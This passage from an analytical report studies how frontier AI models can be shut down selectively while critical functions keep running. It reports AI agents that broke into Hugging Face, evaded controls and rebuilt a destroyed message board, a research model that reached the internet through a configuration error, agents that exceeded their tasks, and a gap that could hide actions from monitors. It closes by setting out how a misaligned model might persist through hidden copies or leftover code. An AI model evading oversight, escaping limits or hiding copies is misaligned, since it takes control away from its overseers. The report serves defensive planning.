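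The legal categories also fitted the technology badly. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the department probably relied on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An order limited to the weights would have fitted those rules best, but it would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would have shut out foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem. The government apparently wanted to stop remote use of the model, but it is doubtful that such use counts as an export.

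More selective restrictions became possible over time. When Mythos 5 returned on June 26, the government limited access to named organizations it had approved from an already small group. Fable 5's return depended on filtering individual requests. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, though it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic cut off the whole model in less than five hours but took more than two weeks to replace that cutoff with a narrower restriction that both sides accepted.

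Withdrawing one model did not remove the ability that worried the government. Anthropic tested less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reports that they found the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others made the same point. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, in three, a difference that means little with so few attempts. The existence of similar models would be a weaker objection to a shutdown in an emergency about misalignment. If the problem is one model's goals, the same skills in other models are no reason to leave it running.

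### What users and defenders lost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The substitute was probably adequate for most of them, since they had managed with it until three days earlier. A model in use for a year would have been harder to withdraw, because companies would have built products around it.

The loudest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless because it took tools from defenders without removing the risk. Anthropic had shown the research behind the order to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", CEPA reports. Some allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

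Nobody seems to have measured what defenders lost. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview in a single release. Across 281 open-source projects, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs by late May, and developers had patched 97 of them. These figures show the kind of work at stake, but the order did not name Mythos Preview, so defenders may have kept access to it. The figures also suggest that there was a greater shortage of people to fix bugs than of models to find them. With some 1,500 known bugs still unpatched, two weeks without the model may have delayed few repairs.

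A week before the order, the White House issued a national security memorandum meant to protect US forces from this kind of loss. As Just Security describes it, no company should be able to disable an AI system those forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government can meet that rule when it orders the shutdown itself, but a developer that found a dangerous fault and wanted to stop the model at once might have to leave the military's copy running until officials agreed.

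Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already broken down. CEPA says Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In June, Anthropic was still challenging the designation in court. Removing Claude from working military systems could have been good evidence about replacing a frontier model, but neither Rozenshtein nor CEPA reports how long the removal took or which uses were hard to replace.

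OpenAI faced the same government pressure before it had released GPT-5.6. It delayed the release at the government's request, which Perez describes as compliance under protest. No customer had to switch anything off, because nobody outside the company was relying on the model yet.

### Stopping the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, Hugging Face stopped an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, but still did not know which model was behind the attack.

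A victim can do this because it controls its own machines and accounts. It doesn't have to meet the second of the five conditions for a selective shutdown, which is finding the model. But it can only cut off access to its own systems. The agents, which were part of an internal OpenAI test, were still running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that from July 13 to 19 they worked on OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

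OpenAI took four days after the disclosure to recognize the agents as its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs those days from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On July 16, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own network and begin stopping the test runs. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found while investigating. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realized that the two incidents were one. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had then deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack, and restricted access to it.

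OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed some of the behavior in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the shared software store they were using as a message board. Staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages, but they did not stop the agents. Evaluations then resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

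OpenAI's new procedure reverses the default for the most severe alerts, so staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should follow within about an hour of detection if everything works. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident.

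Hugging Face also found that it needed AI to respond. Its analysts had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. They first tried commercial frontier models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A government that shut down all frontier models could similarly leave its own investigators without the AI they need.

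### Pauses inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's first pause after the incident halted frontier model runs in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might connect to the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the stopped workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed changes first. This is close to the tool-based rule for deciding what to shut down, and OpenAI could apply it quickly because it owned the jobs and knew which tools each one had.

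As a second measure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports. The longer hold ended on August 28, when OpenAI restarted a large run under new requirements for its training environments, according to JOPR's *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*.

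The third pause affected only Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, much of this work was still waiting for a more secure environment, with safety research first in the queue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1, further tests had convinced the company that Astra was at the critical level. OpenAI was right to act on its suspicion, and would have lost only a few weeks of research if the suspicion had been wrong.

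The pause in September was broader. A research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* adds that other OpenAI agents had recently exceeded their tasks on US government websites. Training and internal use resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, so the pause must have begun around September 20. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the triggering incident to September 2, which may be a misprint.)

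Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, and the company patched the flaws and cut frontier training off from the internet. In a pilot review, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the groups had not verified this.

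Anthropic was slower to pause. In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31 Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It is unclear whether the external evaluations have resumed.

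These pauses were highly selective, partly because they were easy cases. The companies owned the chips, knew which jobs were running and chose when to stop. Few people outside depended on the paused work. Even so, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now requires adds about 20% to the computing used by monitored runs. A hospital would tolerate that overhead much more easily than a shutdown, so monitored operation could be a useful intermediate step for systems that are only under suspicion.

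### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study offers a larger sample than the handful of prominent shutdowns in 2026. It draws on the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms involving AI. That version contains neither the Fable 5 suspension nor the Hugging Face incident. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements. He had fixed the rules for both steps in advance. Removing the 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

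In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez counts something as a stop only if it interrupts the system while the harm is happening. In 2016 a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. Stops are therefore rare in sudden accidents, because a collision is over before anyone outside the machine can act.

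Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 stops, the largest share. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41. Platforms and cloud providers were responsible for 34, and automatic cutoffs inside the system for only 32. The Fable 5 suspension fits this pattern because an institution made the decision and the technical part was simple.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not, much like OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27. Perez divides the other 632, where a stop was possible in principle, into cases that lacked legal or institutional authority and cases that lacked the technology.

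| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems without autonomy | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a person | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Highly autonomous systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three are two breakdowns of the same 632 incidents. They suggest that a law granting shutdown powers would help most with harms such as fraud and false information, and least with vehicles, robots and autonomous agents, where someone has to build the off switch first. Chatbots account for 18 of the 51 physical harms with missing technology, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice.

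How far to trust these numbers depends on the coding. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By back-calculation, chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement on the first question and 41% on the second. The models' agreement was better than chance on both questions, but only modestly so on feasibility. Perez gives no agreement figure for the division into missing authority and missing technology.

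One of Perez's coding rules also favors his main conclusion. He classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority, even though he accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance. A reader who gave that obstacle more weight would count many of these cases under technology instead. The database is also a catalog of failures, so it may omit cases in which a company quietly stopped a system before it did harm. The 80% therefore does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail.

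Perez mainly asked whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped it and whether a stop was feasible. He did not ask which harmless services stopped at the same time, so the study covers only part of the problem of selective shutdown.

### Hosted models and cooperative companies

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were about as easy to stop as frontier models can be. Anthropic hosted them and had not released the weights, so cutting off access at the endpoint was enough. The company also complied with the legal order the same evening it received it, while disputing the reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claims that Anthropic had earlier refused a request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A shutdown would have taken longer with a company that hid a copy or went to court first.

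The models did nothing to prevent the withdrawal. The government feared that people would misuse them, and no one suggested that either model was pursuing its own aims. Nobody had to search for escaped copies or check whether Opus 4.8, which took over the work, had been compromised.

The July agents are a closer comparison, since they evaded controls and rebuilt a channel that OpenAI had destroyed. But they were trying to pass a test, and they depended on evaluation runs that OpenAI could end once it understood what was happening. Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022 a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither involved a capable system planning to survive a shutdown. Axios notes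 that no one yet knows whether people could stop one designed to evade them.

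## Would the spared automation keep working?

Exempting a function from a shutdown order does little good if something the function needs has stopped. If hospitals, banks and utilities lost a model they had used for years, some of the damage would appear in systems that nobody had switched off. The June suspension of Fable 5 does not show the effects of such a loss.

### Three kinds of dependence

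A function may call the stopped model directly. Suppose a program at the hospital sends each referral letter to the frontier model, which puts urgent cases at the top of the scan reader's worklist. The scan reader has its own small model, so it still works, but it no longer receives a worklist. A direct dependence usually shows within seconds or minutes, when the next request fails. If the program runs only at night, staff find out the next morning.

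A function may also share a host or a service with the stopped model. The scan reader might run on chips in the same building, or it might use only the login service there. If it uses only the login service and the operator shuts down the building, radiologists who have already logged in can keep working until their sessions expire, perhaps eight hours later, after which nobody can open a scan.

The slowest failures come through the people who maintain a function. The ventilator software contains no AI, but its engineers might use a coding agent to find faults and write fixes. When the agent stops, the ventilators carry on as before. The loss is felt weeks or months later, when a fault appears and the engineers have to repair code they no longer know well. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity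 agency wrote with eight American and foreign partner agencies, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. (Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes.)

| Dependence | Example | Typical delay before failure | What a one-hour test would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function calls the model | Worklist for the scan reader | Seconds to a day | Most failures |
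| It shares a host or service | Login service in the same building | None to about a day | Only the immediate failures |
| Its maintainers use the model | Engineers who repair ventilator software | Weeks to months | Almost nothing |

The delays are rough estimates. A hospital that blocks the model for an hour and sees no problems has tested only a small part of its dependence, because other failures take longer to appear. An 18-day shutdown, as long as the one in June, would expose only the first of the failures in the third row.

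A function can also survive a shutdown if its buffer lasts until a replacement starts. The buffer might be a tank of drinking water, a printed list of upcoming appointments, or passwords stored on a local server. A hospital that can print its appointments for the next two days has that long to find receptionists.

### The arithmetic of hidden dependence

Most functions need several services, and each is a chance for the people drawing up the exemptions to make a mistake. If a function needs n services and each is correctly spared with probability p, the function survives with probability

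pⁿ.

If officials are right about each service with probability p = 0.98, a function that depends on five services survives with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. With 20 services, the probability falls to about 0.67, so the function has a one-in-three chance of failing despite the high accuracy on each service. To give it a 95% chance of surviving, officials would have to be right about each service with probability 0.997.

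The number of services is easy to underestimate. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure from the Australian research agency CSIRO, lists data sources, software libraries, cloud providers, hardware and update channels among the things an AI system needs to operate. A hospital manager who counts the suppliers that send invoices might find five and miss the other 15, which may be suppliers of those suppliers.

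The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but in practice many have a shared cause. The formula is too pessimistic if, for example, all 20 services run under one cloud account and the only likely mistake is to suspend that account. The function then survives with probability 0.98 instead of 0.67.

Shared causes are much more dangerous when many functions need the same services. Suppose 100 hospitals each need 20 services. If every hospital has its own suppliers and the mistakes are independent, about 67 hospitals keep working, and they can take patients from the other 33. If all the hospitals use the same 20 suppliers, the average number that keep working is the same, but there is a 67% chance that they all do and a 33% chance that none does, leaving no hospital to take the patients.

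Shared causes of failure also make backups less useful. Suppose each of the 20 services has a backup that is also correctly spared with probability 0.98. If the mistakes are independent, a service and its backup both fail only once in 2,500 cases, and the function survives with probability 0.99. If half of the mistakes affect both, for example because the same company runs them, the probability that the function survives falls to about 0.82. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared AI suppliers can expose otherwise independent organizations to the same failure. Two hospitals may have separate buildings, staff and generators and still stop at the same time because both use the same model.

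### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, Texas tried to cut off some users of a shared system while sparing critical ones. Extreme cold disabled so many power plants that the grid operator, ERCOT, was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts, nearly half of its record winter demand, for more than two days. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) describes how the grid came within minutes of a possible total blackout early on February 15. (FERC regulates interstate energy in the United States, and NERC writes grid reliability rules.) ERCOT prevented the blackout by ordering local power companies to disconnect customers in rotation. The cuts lasted nearly three days and reached 20,000 megawatts.

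The companies had lists of critical customers to spare, such as hospitals and police stations. But most of the gas production and processing facilities that the investigators surveyed were not on the lists. Gas fuels many Texas power plants, so cutting power to a gas facility could leave a plant with less fuel and reduce its output. ERCOT had not anticipated this, partly because it orders the cuts but does not choose which circuits to disconnect.

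The effect can feed on itself. If every megawatt that operators cut also removes g megawatts of generation, then closing a shortfall of D megawatts requires cuts of

D ÷ (1 − g).

With g = 0.1 the cuts have to be 11% larger than the original shortfall, and with g = 0.5 they have to be twice as large as it. Nobody knows the value of g for Texas. FERC and NERC found that the cuts "partially contributed" to the fall in gas production, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of the weather, which was also freezing wells and bringing down power lines. Power outages accounted for 15% of the decline in gas processing on February 14, before the rotating cuts began, and for 21% on February 17. The main causes of the crisis were frozen power plants and frozen gas equipment, so a perfect list would have prevented only some of the damage.

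Even so, more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and at least 210 people died in the storm, most of them in connection with the outages. The survival formula leaves out shared causes like the failure to register gas facilities. These facilities were largely missing from the list as a category, not through a separate mistake about each one, and the procedure for joining the list may have been to blame. The state's application form excluded "field services", which FERC and NERC think could have deterred gas producers from seeking protection. An exemption list for AI could fail in the same way if hospitals could register medical devices but not the login services the devices need.

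The exemptions also made it harder to rotate the power cuts. Power companies had to spare critical customers and keep at least another 25% of demand in reserve for automatic emergency cuts. That left fewer circuits to rotate among, and some people went without power for as long as four days. A selective shutdown has a similar limit if the spared functions have to share scarce backup computing, because each additional exemption leaves less for the others.

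Two power companies in the neighboring grid avoided the problem by contacting gas operators during the emergency. They either left the gas facilities connected or checked that the facilities had generators. Texas later passed a law requiring officials to map the electricity supply chain every year and power companies to practice load cuts in summer and winter. The law also allows gas facilities to be designated as critical only if they are prepared to operate in a weather emergency. A similar rule would suit AI, because sparing a function that can't work without the stopped model achieves nothing. Operators could be required to show that a function works without the model before it gets an exemption.

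### Two failures of shared software

Two large computer failures show how a fault in a shared service spreads to functions that have nothing wrong with them. In October 2025, two copies of a program at Amazon Web Services interfered with each other and left an empty address record for a database service in Virginia. The database was intact, but other programs could no longer find it. Amazon restored the record in under three hours, but the system that starts new virtual machines needed the same database and had built up a backlog it couldn't clear. By Amazon's account, new machines weren't starting normally again until about 14 hours after the fault began. Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports about some 3,500 companies.

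Machines already running in Virginia mostly kept running. A scan reader there would have kept working until it needed the database or had to restart. After a selective shutdown, spared functions could fail for the same reason if the closed building also held their address records. They might also stay down for much longer than the original cut lasted.

CrowdStrike's failure in July 2024 came from a program installed on the affected machines. The company's security software runs at the core of Windows, and CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that made the software read past the end of its data, which crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, and Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes,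 but many computers crashed again before they could download the correction. Staff had to go to each one, start it in a recovery mode and delete the file.

A second computer with the same security software would have been a poor backup, because it would probably have crashed too. The failure also shows the danger of sending a shutdown command to every machine, since a faulty command could disable the spared functions and the tools for repairing them.

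The failures surprised both companies, but officials planning a shutdown could warn people and prepare replacements. So the two cases are better evidence about how failures spread than about how much damage a shutdown would do. In an emergency, though, officials might have little more warning than Amazon had.

### How much depends on frontier models?

Current figures do not show how many important functions would fail if a frontier model stopped. The nearest measure comes from a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, which the software company Kiteworks published in July 2026. According to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, 79% of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, more than the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. A company that can't stop its own agent may have to ask the provider to do it, which makes a precise shutdown less likely.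 But the figure does not show what the agents do or whether losing them would matter.

Surveys of how many companies use AI would not show how much they depend on it either. A power company that uses a frontier model to draft newsletters and one that uses it to plan repairs would both count as users. Surveys also miss what Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, which staff use without approval or documentation. For example, an engineer might ask a public chatbot how to fix a controller, and no inventory would record that dependence. Thapa and colleagues think infrastructure operators are adopting generative and agentic AI faster than they are learning to check it, but they don't estimate how much the operators depend on it.

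Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same frontier models because they can't afford to invest in a wide range of them. If he is right, a count weighted by company size would understate the number of businesses that stop at the same time, and some of the small ones may be essential, such as a town's only pharmacy.

CISA describes where operators typically use each kind of AI in industrial control. It organizes this by the Purdue model, a standard way of sorting a plant's equipment into levels.

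| Level | Equipment | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models that look for early signs of faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predictive maintenance and advice to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows and analyze data |

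Language models are mostly at the top, and often work on data the operator has exported from the control network. If a water company's model only reads copies of pump data and writes work orders, the pumps keep running when it stops, though repairs may start to fall behind a few weeks later. This is reassuring about the first hours of a shutdown, but the table describes typical and potential uses without counting them, so it can't show how many plants are exceptions.

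### Designing the functions to be separate

The best reply to the examples above is that engineers can remove much of this dependence in advance. CISA advises operators to ask whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. It also concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A plant that followed this advice would have few direct dependencies on a frontier model in functions where a failure could kill someone.

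The guidance also recommends written procedures for operating with AI and for responding to incidents, and it suggests that staff practice checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or their own senses. Staff who can tell that the AI is wrong can probably also work for a while without it. Practicing manual operation four days a year would take only about 2% of a full-time employee's working days.

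CISA's guidance defines AI broadly enough to include simple rule-based control programs and some automatic safety systems. That does no harm in a document about good practice, but a shutdown order that used the same definition would cover some of the equipment that most needs to keep running.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the operator gives the AI only the permissions and connections it needs, requires human approval for important actions, and keeps a way to undo them. They also want operators to map their dependencies and plan fallbacks. They have failures and attacks in mind, but the same boundaries would limit the damage from a shutdown. In one of their examples, a grid company's AI assistant reads manuals and past incident reports and then suggests which switch to operate. Losing the assistant slows engineers down if they can open the manuals without it,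 but they may be stuck if it has become the only practical way to search them.

Participants in crisis exercises have reached similar conclusions. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a crisis simulation they ran four times at RAND. Participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and their priorities included more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis. This is weak evidence about which designs work, but it suggests that people facing such a decision would want the preparations already made.

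The guidance is voluntary, and a company has little reason to pay for separation if most of the losses from a shutdown would fall on its customers. A law could require a tested fallback for every AI system with an important function, just as hospitals must have backup power. The provider and the user would agree in advance who can trigger the switch, what takes over, and which extra checks people make in the meantime, and then practice the switch. For instance, a bank whose fraud investigators use a frontier model might switch to an older model, have staff review the largest payments, and return to the newer model after an investigation.

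### What to fall back on

The easiest fallback is an older model from the same provider. Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5 in June, and the AI Kill Switch Act would have the government consider requiring such backups. The user keeps the same account and software, but someone has to check that the older model follows the function's instructions properly. The provider may have spare capacity, because stopping the new model frees its chips.

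Keeping a model ready independently of the provider costs more. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, reserving one chip costs about $22,000 a year, and one chip would be enough for a small model such as the scan reader. A backup that needs 14 chips, like Mistral Large 4, would cost about $307,000 a year, which a large hospital group could afford but a village clinic could not.

A model from a competitor protects against the failure of a whole company, but only if the competitor has room for the extra customers. If the stopped provider handled a share s of all requests and everyone moved to the others, their traffic would grow by

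s ÷ (1 − s).

If a provider with 40% of the market shut down and its customers moved to competitors, those competitors would have 67% more work. They could not add that many chips overnight, so hospitals and other important functions would need reserved places in the queue to avoid waiting behind less urgent requests, such as help with homework.

Both options leave AI in charge of the function. If the emergency is about misalignment, the older model may share the fault, and a competitor may have used the same training method. Officials who learned this on the third day would have to widen the order and stop the fallbacks too. Perez's proposed reform includes fallbacks that don't use AI, to prepare for a stop that fails or comes too late. They are also useful when the stop succeeds, because nobody has to show that a paper list or a fixed rule is aligned before using it.

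The main weakness of such fallbacks is capacity. Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent books 600 appointments a day and a receptionist can book 75. The hospital would need eight receptionists to replace the agent. If it has kept only three, they can book 225 a day, and the backlog grows by 375 a day. After an 18-day shutdown, 6,750 appointments would be waiting. In the first section, stopping the agent did little harm because receptionists could answer the telephones, but that holds only as long as the hospital employs enough of them.

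The hospital could reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which appointments matter most. Three receptionists may be plenty for cancer patients and urgent scans. Other patients would wait, which is unpleasant but much safer than delaying everyone equally.

### Why some stops must follow a sequence

A fallback also has to start at the right moment. Perez compares four kinds of stop, which differ in how much must happen before and after the power goes off.

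An escalator is the simplest case. The danger is visible, anyone can press the button, and stopping usually makes riders safer. Even so, engineers distinguish a routine stop, which brings the steps gently to rest, from an emergency stop, which is immediate and can throw people over. Many uses of AI are also simple to stop. If a chatbot stops while helping someone write a letter, the user loses only the letter.

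A chemical plant can't safely stop abruptly, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials under control. Cutting it off at the wrong time may cause an explosion. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, with help from automatic systems that bring it to a safe state. Those safety systems must be spared, because the rest of the plant can stop safely only while they work. If a frontier model had been adjusting the plant's temperatures, the operators would have to return control to the ordinary controllers and confirm that the readings were steady before disconnecting the model.

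A train that stops in a tunnel blocks the line for those behind it, and its passengers may be in more danger there than at a station. On modern trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. When aviation officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". A shutdown order for AI could likewise let a system finish a payment or a transfer of patient records before it stops.

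Agentic AI combines these difficulties, because several companies control different parts of the system and its unfinished work is spread across other people's computers. A capable system may also act against the shutdown. Perez does not claim that each kind of stop is always harder than the one before. A railway and a chemical plant are hard to stop for different reasons, and both reasons may apply to an AI system.

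The Lac-Mégantic disaster of 2013 shows what can happen when responders shut down a machine that something else depends on. An engineer parked an oil train on a slope in Quebec and set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure then slowly leaked away, and nobody had secured the train by other means. It rolled into the town, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people.

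For a hospital or a utility, an orderly shutdown might go as follows:

1. Start the fallback and check that it works.
2. Stop sending new work to the model, and let transactions that are nearly complete finish.
3. Revoke the agent's credentials, then stop its program and the model.
4. Watch whatever the model had been controlling until it is stable.

Each step takes time during which the dangerous system keeps running. Waiting t minutes is worthwhile if

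h × t < L,

where h is the expected harm per minute from the running system and L is the loss that an orderly handover avoids. If the system is only misreading invoices, h is close to zero and the bank can wait until the evening. If it is copying itself to other computers, h rises every minute, and responders may have to cut first and repair the damage afterwards. A function that can't tolerate an abrupt cut therefore needs a fallback that starts by itself. The autonomous shutdowns that OpenAI is planning would make this more urgent, since no one would be available to work through the list.

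Some functions can't restart quickly, whatever the sequence. In a scenario Perez describes, a misaligned agent takes power from the desalination plants that provide most of a country's drinking water. Even after the agent is stopped, the plants need days to recover. Something similar happened in September 2026, when a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. If the plants need four days to restart, the country needs four days of stored water, however good its software is.

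### Which functions could be separated, and at what cost

The example functions above rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to separate. These ratings are judgments based on the mechanisms already described, because nobody has tested these functions in a real shutdown.

| Function | Can it run without frontier models? | What it still needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relay or ventilator controller | Yes, for weeks or longer | Engineers who can repair it unaided | Regular practice |
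| Scan reader on the hospital's own server | Yes, if its login and worklist are local too | A local copy of both | Some equipment and testing |
| Scan reader on rented chips | Only if its building stays open | A reserved chip elsewhere | About $22,000 a year per chip |
| Card fraud scorer | Usually, but disputed payments may pile up | Investigators who can work without the model | Staff, and more delayed payments |
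| Scheduling agent | No | An older model or enough receptionists | Reserved computing or wages |
| Repair planning that only a frontier model can still do | No | People who relearn the work | Months or years of training |

The top of the table is encouraging because the functions whose sudden failure would kill people fastest are mostly old, simple and local. Keeping them separate from frontier models mainly requires operators not to add one later for convenience. For the functions in the middle rows, the obstacle is cost, which is modest for a large organization.

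The last row is the most worrying because a company can rent another chip in minutes but has no similar way to replace an engineer who remembers how its pumps were repaired before the AI took over. Separation costs the least while those engineers still work there, but the company also sees the least need for it then.

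## Could a misaligned system survive inside the spared functions?

Suppose a developer stops the frontier model behind the hospital's scheduling agent because it turns out to be misaligned. The scan reader, the ventilators and the login service keep running, and so does a small language model that drafts letters to patients. While people still trusted the frontier model, it may have had access to some of these systems, written code for them or produced their training data, so responders need to know what it could have left behind.

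### Four things that might remain

A stored copy is a file of weights that is saved on a disk but not running. The hospital's backup server might hold one because an engineer downloaded the model for a test, or because an AI agent put it there. A running copy still performs inference, but under another job's name, so the cloud provider's records might list it as a scan reader.

The frontier model may also have written code or changed settings that are still in place, such as a nightly script, a user account or an alarm limit. These work as ordinary software, so stopping the model doesn't affect them. Lastly, a spared model may have an inherited trait, an unwanted tendency it acquired from the stopped model. The letter-writing model could have one if its developer trained it on the frontier model's answers.

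| What remains | What it needs | What it could do | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored copy | About a terabyte of disk for a very large model, and someone or something to start it | Nothing until it runs, then whatever the original could do | A very large file, or the transfer that put it there |
| Running copy | Several large chips, electricity, and a network connection to affect anything outside | Most of what the original could do, using any accounts it can still reach | Memory, power use or traffic that doesn't fit the declared job |
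| Earlier code and settings | A few kilobytes and permissions that date from before the shutdown | Only what the code specifies, unless it can call another model | Records of past changes, or equipment that misbehaves |
| Inherited trait | A spared model whose training data came partly from the stopped one | Act on the trait with its own tools and abilities | Tests that happen to recreate the situation in which the trait appears |

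A stored or running copy preserves the whole system, while leftover code and inherited traits preserve only some of its effects because they lack the original's knowledge and its ability to make new plans. They can still do damage, and they are much smaller and harder to notice than a full copy.

### Why most spared systems could not host a copy

Most narrow systems have far too little memory to run a frontier model. In principle, the scan reader's server could keep the weights on disk and read them as needed. A compressed trillion-weight model takes up 525 gigabytes, which a disk that delivers 5 gigabytes a second would take 105 seconds to read. If the server had to read the whole model for each token, a 1,000-token answer would take 29 hours. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, but even if that made the model twenty times faster, each answer would take about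 an hour and a half.

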